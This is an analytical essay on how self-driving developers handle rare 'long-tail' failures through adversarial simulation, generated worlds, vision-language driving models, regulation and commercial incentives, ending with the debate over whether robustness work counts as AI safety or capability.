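Simulation can make dangerous events more frequent. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, built simulated traffic from records of ordinary driving, then trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous move. The cars around the test vehicle behave normally almost all the time. They discarded moments when no crash was imminent from the network's training data. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and without this filtering the training got stuck from the start.

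Hostile traffic makes a car look more dangerous than it is, so the method reduces the weight of each crash. Suppose a cut-in happens naturally in one test out of 10,000, and the network makes it happen in one out of ten. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. With the right weights, the estimated crash rate matches the rate in ordinary traffic on average, but measuring it takes far fewer tests.

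On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once every 310 tests, compared with once every 6.3 million in ordinary simulated traffic. Estimating its crash rate to within about 30% took 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. The speed-up was about 2,400 times at a simulated roundabout and ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times across all the experiments. The experiments also included driving a real car on two test tracks while a simulator supplied the surrounding traffic.

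A speed-up of 2,100 times would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to about 130,000. But the method can test only for dangers that somebody has built into the simulation, so it is very good for measuring how a car handles familiar kinds of conflict and much less useful for discovering unfamiliar ones.

### Training against an adversary

Feng and colleagues used hostile traffic to test a car and left training with it for future study. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, an adversarial training method that treats training as a game between a driving program and an attacker that controls another road user.

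Each round starts with a real traffic scene from Waymo's published data, loaded into a simulator. The attacker generates several plausible paths for the other road user and estimates how well the driving program would do against each one, using the program's recent attempts at the same scene. It then picks a path with a probability proportional to

(how likely the path is in normal traffic) × e^(−J/τ),

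where J is the driving program's expected score and τ sets how strongly the attacker favours damaging paths. The program practises against the chosen path and improves. The attacker then learns to generate more of the paths that still cause trouble, with a penalty for straying too far from normal traffic. A very small τ makes it choose the worst path every time, which gave poorer results, probably because the attacks overwhelmed a program that had barely learned to drive.

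The most relevant test used high-risk scenes from real logs that the researchers had kept out of training. They ran the scenes in a simulator, with other vehicles able to react:

| Training method | Scenes with a near miss | Average shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed logs only | 89.5% | 0.59 seconds |
| CAT, an earlier adversarial method | 83.0% | 0.83 seconds |
| Attacker with fixed rules | 74.5% | 0.86 seconds |
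| ADV-0 | 63.5% | 0.99 seconds |

A near miss here means coming close without colliding, so the rate could also fall because more near misses became crashes. The longer time to collision and smoother driving suggest that the improvement is real. It is also encouraging that training against invented attacks helped in real scenes.

But these programs drive poorly by commercial standards. Even in ordinary replayed traffic, those trained with ADV-0 crashed in about 16% of scenes, compared with 21% for those trained only on replayed logs. A company whose cars already avoid nearly all such crashes might gain much less. The theory guarantees a minimum level of performance in real traffic only if that traffic is close enough to the model of normal traffic, and this is the assumption most likely to fail for edge cases.

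A general AI model can also make other cars in a simulation drive dangerously. *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to redraw the path of a car near the one in training, so that it might brake suddenly or cut in. In difficult traffic across three simulated towns, the trained program crashed in about 34% of drives, compared with 48% and 57% for two earlier methods. In normal traffic the differences were small, and one of the earlier methods had fewer collisions per kilometre.

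### Waymo's generated driving worlds

Editing the path of an existing car won't create new kinds of objects or weather. To simulate those, Waymo uses a world model, an AI model that generates an environment and changes it in response to what the car does. Waymo (2026) built the model on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

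Engineers can use Waymo's model to generate a scene from a written description, change the road layout and traffic, or replay a recorded drive along a different route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

Waymo says that most simulation models in the industry are trained only on the developer's own driving data, while Genie's broader training lets it depict situations Waymo's fleet has never observed. This seems a real advantage, but Waymo has published no figures on whether its cars drive better as a result. "Hyper-realistic" is also the company's own description of the scenes, and it presumably has few real lidar recordings of elephants to check them against.

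Being able to simulate a flood was not enough to prevent Waymo's cars from failing in real ones. Waymo showed its simulated flood in February 2026, before both its flooded-road recall and the November floods that trapped its cars in San Francisco. It has not disclosed whether it had trained or tested the cars on simulated floods before then, so these failures aren't evidence against the method.

### Putting general knowledge in the car

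The general models described so far are tools for engineers, but other developers put one in the car. A vision-language model learns from huge collections of images and text and can answer questions about a picture. Developers can extend it to also produce a driving path, which makes it a vision-language-action model.

Researchers hope that broad pretraining will give driving systems common sense. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball rolling into the street. A child may be running after it, so the car should slow down before any child is visible. A model trained only on driving logs would need enough recorded cases of children following balls to learn the connection. A vision-language model may have learned it from stories, videos or road-safety advice. Such knowledge might also help it distinguish a stop sign fixed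 in the ground from one held by a road worker.

Alpamayo, from the chipmaker Nvidia, is a prominent attempt to use such reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced a model that writes out a chain of causes and effects and predicts a path for the car. Nvidia reports that the model does better in long-tail conditions, and the company has also tested it on a vehicle. Outside researchers have since tested later versions, with mixed results.

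Response time is a serious obstacle. Yu and colleagues conclude that slow, deliberate reasoning has yet to be reconciled with control decisions that take milliseconds. Huang and colleagues found that their driving model, nuVLA, took 0.2 seconds to plan a path directly and 1.7 seconds when it wrote out its reasoning first, on a powerful workstation graphics card. At 45 mph, a car travels about 13 feet in the shorter time and 113 feet in the longer. The written reasoning didn't improve the planning score, which was 70.2 with it and 70.9 without.

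One way around the problem is to run the slower model on a larger computer outside the car. In *HERMES*, Tang, You and colleagues (2026) used a large cloud-based model to describe the hazards in each scene and recommend how to respond. A small model designed to run in real time then planned the path using this advice. They report better results than earlier methods on Waymo's long-tail dataset. But they computed the advice in advance, so the experiment did not test whether it would reach a moving car in time. A car that relied on the cloud would also need to operate safely when the connection failed.

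### Models that do not follow their own reasoning

The usual measure of a planned path is its distance from the path the recorded driver took, which is unfair when a scene has several right answers. Xu and colleagues had experts rate three possible five-second paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and they score a model by how well its path agrees with those ratings.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea in KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 scenarios recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at high speed. A model's path earns up to 10 points if it is close to an expert's, up to 7 if its speed is wrong, up to 4 if it is safe but ignores the instruction, and 0 if it leads to a crash. The paper also compares the path with the steering and speed changes that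 the model described in its reasoning.

| Model | Type | Average score | Scenarios where path and reasoning fully agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | End-to-end driving, no written reasoning | 3.3 | n/a |
| DMAD | End-to-end driving, no written reasoning | 3.5 | n/a |
| AutoVLA | Driving, with reasoning | 3.1 | 29% |
| OneVL | Driving, with reasoning | 3.9 | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving, with reasoning | 4.7 | 16% |
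| Alpamayo 2 | Driving, with reasoning | 5.1 | 14% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Robotics | 4.4 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General | 4.2 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General | 4.1 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 3.6 | 30% |

None of the models had trained on this dataset. The three general models did surprisingly well, scoring higher than UniAD and DMAD, two systems built for driving, though Claude Haiku's lead over DMAD was tiny. Flash and Haiku are their makers' faster and cheaper lines, so larger models might do better. Alpamayo 2 did best, which suggests that a model benefits from driving-specific training on top of general ability.

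Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. Most do, but AutoVLA did worse than both UniAD and DMAD. The written reasoning doesn't seem to explain the advantage. When the researchers removed it, Alpamayo 2's score rose from 5.06 to 5.10, and none of the four driving models they tested this way had its score change by more than 0.16. Even nonsensical reasoning only moderately worsened the paths of the two Alpamayo models.

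Across all the reasoning models tested, the path and the reasoning disagreed on at least one action in 50% to 97% of scenarios. This is a strict test, and on average 56% of the actions in Alpamayo 2's reasoning did match its path. Of the ten models, all but the two Alpamayo models scored higher when a simple program carried out the actions they described, replacing their own paths.

Wagner and colleagues take this as a sign that written reasoning is more trustworthy for auditing than people assume, because it usually describes a better action than the one the model takes. That makes the reasoning useful as advice, but much less useful to an investigator who wants to know why the car hit something. If the reasoning describes slowing down and the path keeps the same speed, the reasoning doesn't explain the path.

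The scores for Waymo's and Motional's datasets are also limited because the tests are open-loop, meaning that they judge a planned path without letting other road users react to it. Wagner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between their score and a simulator's score for full drives. This is higher than the correlation for the usual distance measure, but it still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

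### What targeted training adds

Work zones are some of the clearest evidence that general models need specific training. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 7,000 images from 18 US cities. No two work zones are quite alike, and the signs alone had 360 different texts. One sequence shows a real case of Koopman's example, in which a road worker turns a sign from "stop" to "slow".

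Two general detection models, which are supposed to find any object a user names, scored 2.9 and 4.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy for objects in work zones. Mask R-CNN, an older and more specialised type of model, scored about 30 after training on the new dataset. A vision-language model also described the scenes better after training, but it still mentioned many objects that weren't there.

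These general models are now old, and some of their errors may have come from unfamiliar terms. A model that doesn't know which object is a "tubular marker" might still recognise it as something a car shouldn't hit. 30 out of 100 is not very good, given the targeted training and images taken almost entirely in daylight and decent weather.

Huang and colleagues found a similar gap with newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55% of multiple-choice questions about driving decisions correctly. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, answered 43% correctly before training on the nuReasoning clips and 78% afterwards. The gap between Gemini and the trained model was larger on questions about distances and other measurements, where Gemini scored 4% and the trained model 37%.

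Part of this improvement probably comes from the smaller model's familiarity with the test. Training may have taught it both to make better driving decisions and to classify them as the labellers do. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the decision labels with access to the path the car later took, and human experts agreed with 85% of its drafts, so it can evidently classify driving decisions well when it has enough information.

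The planning results are more informative because they concern what the car would do. The overall score penalizes collisions and leaving the road. The rest of the score combines progress, comfort and similarity to the recorded driver, with similarity weighted at 50%.

| Model | Training on the rare-scene clips | Collision avoidance | Similarity to the driver | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
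| Alpamayo 1.5 | None | 90.3 | 33.8 | 50.5 |
| UniAD | Driving | 88.9 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | Driving | 90.2 | 52.0 | 57.9 |
| AutoVLA | Driving and decisions | 90.9 | 49.9 | 59.1 |
| nuVLA | Driving | 94.9 | 55.2 | 65.0 |
| nuVLA | Driving and all reasoning labels | 96.3 | 62.2 | 73.1 |

Alpamayo's collision score was about the same as those of UniAD, DiffusionDrive and AutoVLA, even though they had trained on the clips and it had not. Huang and colleagues treat its low overall score as a sign of how hard it is to transfer existing models to rare scenes, but it lost most of its points for driving differently from the recorded human or car, which may not matter much for safety.

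Targeted training still improved the best model, nuVLA. Adding labels that explained the scene, the decision and the risks of alternatives raised its score from 65.0 to 73.1, even though it wrote no reasoning while planning. Together with the KITScenes results, this suggests that explanations help a driving model more when it trains on them than when it writes them while driving.

### How much comes from general capability

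nuReasoning allows a rough estimate of how much rare-scene performance comes from general capability and how much from targeted work, which no study has separated cleanly. When nuVLA trained on NAVSIM, a dataset with less emphasis on rare scenes, it scored 52.6 on the nuReasoning test. Training on the rare-scene clips instead raised the score to 65.0, and adding the reasoning labels raised it to 73.1. Together, the targeted data and labels closed about 43% of the gap between 52.6 and a perfect score. Some of that gain may have come from matching the test's cameras and format rather than from practice with rare scenes.

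The other 52.6 points reflect training on driving as well as general capability. Separating the two would require training the same model without its vision-language pretraining, and Huang and colleagues report no such version. AutoVLA and the driving-only nuVLA, which both have this pretraining, scored between one and nine points higher than UniAD and DiffusionDrive, which don't. But the models also differ in other ways, so that range is only a loose guide to what pretraining contributes.

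On this evidence, better general models would probably make cars somewhat more robust even if nobody worked on rare scenes. The best support for this is the general models' scores on KITScenes, but those scores don't justify leaving the long tail to general progress. Even the best model averaged only about halfway up the KITScenes scale, and selected scenes and labels brought large further gains in nuReasoning.

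The division is also becoming less clear, because general models now do much of the targeted work. Gemini finds and labels rare clips and generates adversarial traffic, and Waymo builds its generated scenes on Genie. Progress in general AI makes targeted work easier, but a company still has to decide to do it and check that it worked. Waymo's cars, for example, continued to pass school buses after a session to collect training data on those buses.

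## Where safety work and launch work were the same, and where they parted

Getting stuck in a flood and driving past a loading school bus are both long-tail failures for a robotaxi, but only the flood directly costs the company money, because a robotaxi that passes the bus still finishes its trip and collects the fare. A company that cared only about revenue would fix the flooding problem and leave the school bus problem alone unless somebody penalised it.

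Long-tail work also varies in its aims. Engineers can teach the car to handle a rare scene correctly, or to recognize that it can't and stop or ask for help. Managers can choose how much speed, comfort and coverage to give up for lower risk. The company can also produce evidence that outsiders can check. The table compares how each kind of work turned out in the main cases. "Business" covers launching a service, keeping it running and selling driver assistance.

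| Case | Handling the scene | Noticing, then stopping or asking | Choosing what to give up | Evidence for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Served both | Business over safety: one operator per car | Business over safety: less hard braking | Very little, and Arizona required none |
| Cruise, 2023 | Served both | Served neither: the fallback stop dragged a pedestrian | Business over safety: the fleet kept running | Business over safety, then neither |
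| Tesla driver assistance | Served both, but with a weak business reason | Safety over business: stricter warnings | Disputed: cameras without radar | Business over safety: redacted crash reports |
| Waymo, school buses and work zones | Served both | Served both when staff answered correctly | Safety over business: freeway pauses | Served both: Waymo needs it to return to freeways |
| Waymo, power cut | Served both | Served neither once the queue grew | Safety over business: suspended service | Business over safety at first: a claim of confidentiality |

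Handling the scene correctly was the only work that served both safety and launch in every case. If Uber's software had kept track of objects when their labels changed, the ride would probably have been smoother as well as safer. But companies also had a commercial reason to settle for a quick repair, which gets cars back on the freeway sooner than a thorough one.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that engineers traditionally judge a system's safety within a given environment and often rely on a person to keep it there, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. A driverless car has to recognize and enforce its own operating limits, and respond sensibly to heavy rain that wasn't forecast. This helps the business only up to a point, because a car that asks for help too often blocks the street and keeps its passenger waiting. A driver-assistance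 system has to ask the customer for help, and the customer may have paid for the system to avoid such interruptions.

Trade-offs never clearly served both safety and launch, which is nearly true by definition. If a setting made the car both safer and faster, the engineers would adopt it and there would be no trade-off. Some trade-offs were between two safety aims, as when Waymo's cars had to weigh blocking other vehicles against staying stopped for a school bus.

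Safety evidence helped the business when it made the company look good or when a regulator required it. Waymo published its favourable crash data but did not at first publish its count of stopped cars. Cruise publicised its average crash rate but not the fact that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

### How the law makes rare harm expensive

Permits, recalls, liability and public trust can all turn a rare harm into lost revenue. A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, wrote that this is largely the point of liability law, which ideally makes a risk costly for someone who can reduce it. The commenter added that this fails when nobody knows about the risk or the law is bad.

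In the driving cases, permits mattered much more than liability. Cruise's penalties for poor disclosure came to less than a third of its average daily loss in 2023, but losing its driverless permits stopped the whole service.

A company can lose its permit over a minor crash. In 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign after rounding errors shut down its software. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), California withdrew the permit and required a safety driver when it let the company return the following year. A federal recall covered three cars.

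Until this year, California's DMV could formally punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 also let it limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles operate. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the steps required before a commercial launch. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles at each stage for light vehicles. It must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

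The mileage requirement is very low, about a tenth of the distance human drivers go between reported crashes. Smith once estimated that a car would need to drive more than 700,000 miles unassisted to show, with 99% confidence, that it crashes less often than conventional cars. Most of the evidence that a car is safe therefore has to come from the safety case.

A narrow restriction can disrupt service beyond the area it covers, as Waymo found with the DMV's freeway order in November 2026. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that Waymo had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas and paused it in all five, although only two are in California. None of its cars' entries into work zones had caused a collision. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV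 wants proof covering emergency vehicles and other hazards as well as work zones before it lifts the order.

Narrower penalties may create a better incentive than the threat of a complete shutdown. A regulator will hesitate to close a whole service over a few cars in the wrong lane, and a company can come to discount a penalty that regulators almost never impose.

Other parts of the California rules have weaker effects. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that since 1 July police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The notice carries no set penalty, so its effect on the company depends on how the DMV responds.

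Companies must also report immobilised cars, including how long each stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars from the same fleet stopped together. This is the information that was missing after San Francisco's power cut. But a stop counts only if someone has to collect the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Of the 1,593 long stops that day, only about 60 would have counted.

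Companies must report hard braking by test vehicles on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. That could give them the same reason Uber had to suppress braking. But they must also report what kind of object triggered the braking, which should help the DMV tell needless stops from justified ones.

The federal government doesn't approve a self-driving system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mainly concern conventional equipment, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. A company whose car lacks required equipment can seek an exemption. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that Amazon's Zoox obtained one in the summer of 2026. A software recall costs a company little if its cars already have the update and keep running, as with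 Waymo's school-bus recall, so it is a weaker incentive than losing a permit.

NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests to measure them. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that manufacturers should know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. Such tests would help with known situations, such as school buses and work zones, but less with situations nobody has thought to test, and companies might tune their cars to the tests. NHTSA is also trying to make launches easier and has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless cars.

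Congress was considering broader rules, but neither of the two main bills had passed the full House by mid-June. The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute dedicated to autonomous vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the bill advanced by only 12 votes to 11 in February, amid a dispute over its limits on state and local authority. If such a law ended California's power over permits without creating a federal equivalent, it would remove the strongest link between safety and revenue in these cases.

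A plan for driverless trucks had much wider support. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that a committee voted 62–2 in May for a bill that would require truck makers to show, through a safety case, that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones.

Britain has already passed a more complete law, though the government does not plan to have it fully in force until the second half of 2027. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. An authorised company is responsible for how the car drives itself, and a person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for its driving. In Uber's Tempe crash, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the human operator. The Act also makes it a crime for a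 company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give false information, and it restricts marketing that could mislead drivers into thinking a car can drive itself. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victims of a self-driving crash and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

Public trust affects revenue too, but customers and bystanders may judge the cars differently. The California State Assembly cites a San Francisco survey in which 72.5% of people who ride in driverless cars trusted them, compared with 51% of pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of other drivers. A company that listened only to its passengers would miss much of the distrust and overlook some of the people its cars put at risk.

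### A parked car is safe

One objection to treating safety as a measure of progress is that safety is only part of competence. A robotaxi that keeps to easy roads, stops when in doubt and gets help from remote staff could have an excellent crash record and still be a worse driver than an ordinary person, who can drive almost anywhere. If the cars were as competent as people, the argument goes, companies would already be replacing human drivers on a huge scale.

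Waymo's crash record covers selected cities and leaves out freeways, which is a good reason not to read too much into it. But Waymo measures crashes per mile, so it can't improve the rate just by driving less. Running a large taxi service also takes a lot of competence, even if it takes less than a human driver has. A company can reduce crashes by improving the car or by having it do less, but only improving the car opens new markets.

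A parked car is also unsafe if it blocks a fire station. San Francisco's emergency responders had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work by August 2023, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Many of the cars had stopped to avoid a crash. Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed that any of these cases harmed a person, but they still treat them as safety problems because delaying responders puts people at risk.

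### Why a good average is not enough

Car makers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Robotaxi companies often argue that they have achieved it because their cars cause less harm on average than human drivers. Koopman, the engineer, and Widen, a law professor, propose instead that a vehicle is acceptably safe if a safety case shows that it meets a set of constraints. Low average risk would normally be one of them. Others might limit the risk that a particular group faces, forbid breaking traffic laws, or require a car to leave the travel lanes when a fire truck approaches with its siren on.

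They give the example of a technology that halves road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. In a hypothetical town with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, the total would fall to 50, but 40 of those would be pedestrians. The technology would make people in cars safer by putting people on foot in more danger. They also describe a car that rolls through stop signs when the junction looks clear. Even if this prevented enough rear-end collisions to reduce harm overall, the company would be automating a violation of the law, and would be in serious trouble if the car failed to detect a pedestrian.

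American regulators already work partly this way. Koopman and Widen observe that NHTSA looks for specific defects and has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall effect on safety. Waymo still faced the school-bus recall and the freeway ban despite its low rate of injury crashes. This approach seems right because a company can fix a known defect without giving up the benefits of the rest of the system.

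Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a comparison to a company testing a cancer drug, which can't escape the rules on trials by arguing that people would die of cancer anyway. The analogy is a good argument for rules during testing, but it is less helpful for deciding what to approve, since regulators approve cancer drugs with severe side effects if the benefits are large enough.

The weakness of Koopman and Widen's definition is that almost anything can become a constraint. Their list of safety problems includes robotaxis drawing passengers away from public transport, which is safer than driving, so a car could count as less safe because it became popular. They also accept that some constraints might make the roads more dangerous overall, and somebody has to decide when a constraint is worth the added danger.

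How often safety and launch work coincide depends heavily on how safety is defined. If safety means fewer deaths in total, launching a car that is better than human drivers is safety work, and every month of delay leads to more deaths. If safety means meeting every constraint, the same launch can be unsafe until the company fixes a defect that affects only a handful of trips.

### Can a company fix the tail one problem at a time?

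Wentworth argues that fixing problems as they come up cannot handle a long tail. The main example is a fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month. About once a year, the insurer has a month with $5 million in claims, and about once every ten years, a month with $25 million. In general, claims of N million dollars arrive every N^1.5 months. Wentworth concludes that the insurer's expected profit is minus infinity, because the largest fires are too expensive for their rarity to compensate.

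The insurer then starts preventing each kind of fire after it first happens. Within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of fires, but its expected profit is still minus infinity, because the worst fires have different causes and haven't happened yet. It has also lost the medium-sized fires that might have served as a warning.

The infinite loss doesn't follow from these figures. A $5 million month once a year costs about $0.4 million a month on average, and a $25 million month once in ten years costs about $0.2 million. A $125 million month would come about once in 116 years and add less than $0.1 million. These amounts shrink fast enough for the total to be finite. For the loss to be infinite, a fire five times as large would have to be at most five times as rare. A commenter also pointed out that an insurer's losses are limited, since it can't pay for more buildings than it covers.

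Wentworth's argument about cars requires only a very large number of different problems, not infinite losses. A car might have 100 subsystems, and a failure might require six of them to interact in an unusual way. Wentworth puts the number of possibilities at 100^6, or a trillion. (Counting each set of six only once gives about 1.2 billion, still too many to fix one by one.) If 30% of failures are like this, fixing all the others would still leave that 30%, an improvement in reliability of only about half a nine.

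In a reply, one commenter accepts that much of the value lies in the tail but argues that it arrives once the failure rate falls below a threshold. People won't use a product that fails too often, and other companies won't build on it, but once it is reliable enough to sell, the income pays for further improvement. As an illustration, the commenter suggests that a failure rate of 0.1% might win 1% of the potential market, 0.01% might win half, and 0.001% might win 99%. The threshold may be very low and take more work to reach than people expect, but ordinary testing and fixing could be enough in some fields.

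Some of the driving failures resemble the ones Wentworth describes. The Cruise dragging required a hit-and-run, a misjudged impact and a map error, among other things. Waymo's work-zone repairs also fit the claim that patching one problem won't fix the next, since the cars failed to recognize closed ramps in Phoenix and then drove between cones in the Bay Area. But Uber's crash depended heavily on one bad design decision, and Waymo traced its main school-bus fault to two interacting parts rather than six.

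The overall record is hard to reconcile with a limit of half a nine. Karpathy estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, and Waymo went from needing a driver in every car to running a large commercial service. But both companies did more than fix problems one at a time. Waymo also used operating limits, remote assistance and fallback stops, which can protect people in situations the engineers never listed. In the comments, Wentworth's side accepts stress testing and other methods that go beyond waiting for failures. Waymo's success therefore counts against the pessimism about cars more than against the narrower claim about patching.

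The threshold reply explains the business history better. Argo's owners stopped funding it before the company reached a threshold that would support a large service, while Waymo reached one on city streets and grew quickly. But a company faces more than one threshold. Waymo first reached one on Chandler's easy roads and has not yet securely reached one on freeways. Tesla's driver assistance had a much lower threshold because its customers handle the rare cases themselves.

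The remaining harm can still be large after a company reaches a commercial threshold. If the company cuts its failure rate tenfold and then runs ten times as many cars, the number of failures stays the same, so the public can face as much total danger as before while the company earns ten times the fares. This growth also partly addresses Wentworth's worry about losing the warnings, since a larger fleet encounters rare problems more often.

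The insurance story may fit the risks to companies better than the risks on the roads. One comment cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that ruined itself in about 45 minutes in 2012 after someone accidentally connected a program for generating test orders to the real market. A single robotaxi crash can do only limited damage, but it can cost the owner far more than that damage, as happened with Cruise. For a company that depends on a permit, preventing the next rare and serious failure can be worth a great deal even after the service is profitable.

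## What the driving case implies for labelling robustness work in general-purpose AI

A robotaxi company that needs a permit to operate has good reason to itself pay for preventing rare failures. People who want to reduce AI risks more broadly have to decide whether similar work on general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and agents that carry out tasks with software tools, needs their support. Their answer often depends on whether they call the work safety or capability.

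The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists jobs at leading AI companies. A critical forum post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, reports that 80,000 Hours took down a software engineering job on a "Human Data Team" because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original posting had suggested. A job title can't show whether the work is for safety or capabilities, since the same tools for collecting human feedback might teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write better code.

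AI companies apply the safety label to their own staff. OpenAI's estimate of how much effort its researchers put into "Safety & Alignment" rose 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how much AI agents speed up the company's own research. OpenAI lists the report on its website under safety as well as research. The safety listing is defensible because outsiders need to know how fast AI is accelerating its own development, but it shows how broadly the label can be applied.

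The label also matters because work meant for safety can make AI more capable in general, a side effect called a capabilities externality. If advanced AI is dangerous, research that speeds up its development could do more harm than good, even if it makes today's products safer.

### Robustness as a safety problem

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) list robustness as one of four main safety problems in machine learning, and they use driving to explain it. A car should recognise a stop sign that is tilted, partly hidden or shown on an LED display, but ignore one on a shirt, an open gate or a raised toll-booth arm. Even petabytes of driving data had not made cars robust to such cases, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in environments more complex than a road.

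Hendrycks and colleagues don't want to leave robustness work to the market because they think market incentives produce only partly robust systems. A company has reason to prepare for unusual events it has already seen, but much less reason to prepare for events that no one has experienced. Competition can weaken even the ordinary incentives. Their example is Boeing, which made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

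The driving record since 2021 supports the general point but not quite the dividing line. Commercial incentives took Waymo well beyond what most people would call partly robust, but its cars still had trouble with school buses and work zones, which were familiar situations. How much a failure costs the company seems to matter at least as much as whether the failure is new.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want systems to be more robust than people, because people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19. A robotaxi company can build a business without meeting that standard. Its cars need to do well compared with human drivers, but nobody expects them to handle situations that no human driver could.

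### General capability and commercial value

Dan Hendrycks, the paper's lead author, has since argued that safety researchers should avoid adding to general capabilities, the abilities that help with almost everything, such as prediction, reasoning and planning. For image recognition, Hendrycks measures these by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because models that do better on it tend to do better on many other tasks. Training a model to resist deliberately misleading images lowers its ImageNet accuracy, so by this measure the training doesn't add to general capabilities. If it ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capability researchers would start working on it, and Hendrycks thinks safety researchers should then move to something else.

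Hendrycks treats commercial value as a separate matter. Companies are more likely to deploy a system that seems safe, so safety work could make dangerous AI arrive slightly sooner, but Hendrycks considers this effect very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, disagreed in 2023. Companies can't use machine learning in many applications because it is unreliable, so robustness work that succeeds in practice will make products more valuable. The same is true of work on honesty, because a company will hesitate to launch a chatbot that confidently makes false statements. Christiano thinks a rule against making AI more valuable would exclude a lot of good safety work.

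Christiano would instead weigh the two effects against each other:

value of a project = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI,

where X is how much harm a unit of acceleration does compared with the good a unit of safety does. Take one project that yields ten units of safety and one of acceleration, and another that yields one unit of safety and no acceleration. The project with the externality is better as long as 10 − X is greater than 1, or X is less than 9. A rule of avoiding all externalities would choose the other project whatever the value of X.

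Christiano also thinks people overestimate the acceleration. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities, he guesses they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even adding 10% more capability researchers might speed it up by only about 3%, because the field is crowded and computing power matters so much. These are rough guesses, and a single influential idea could easily have a larger effect than average.

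Hendrycks replies that researchers don't know X, that their employers want more capable models, and that they can usually persuade themselves their own project is worth it. A habit of minimising externalities may therefore lead to better choices than a case-by-case calculation, even if the calculation is right in principle.

The driving cases partly support both positions. The map error that helped set Cruise's car moving again in 2023 cost the company a great deal of money, but correcting it would have taught engineers nothing about AI in general. Hendrycks is therefore right that commercial value and general capability differ. But teaching a car to handle a rare scene helped the business in every main case, as Christiano would expect.

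Safety and capability are harder to separate in a product meant to be generally useful. In early 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Fortune (2022) reported that test customers much preferred InstructGPT, although it did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks. The work did not improve general capabilities as measured by those benchmarks, but it did by Hendrycks's own list, which includes helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. Critics now blame this line of work for bringing forward ChatGPT and the rush of investment that followed.

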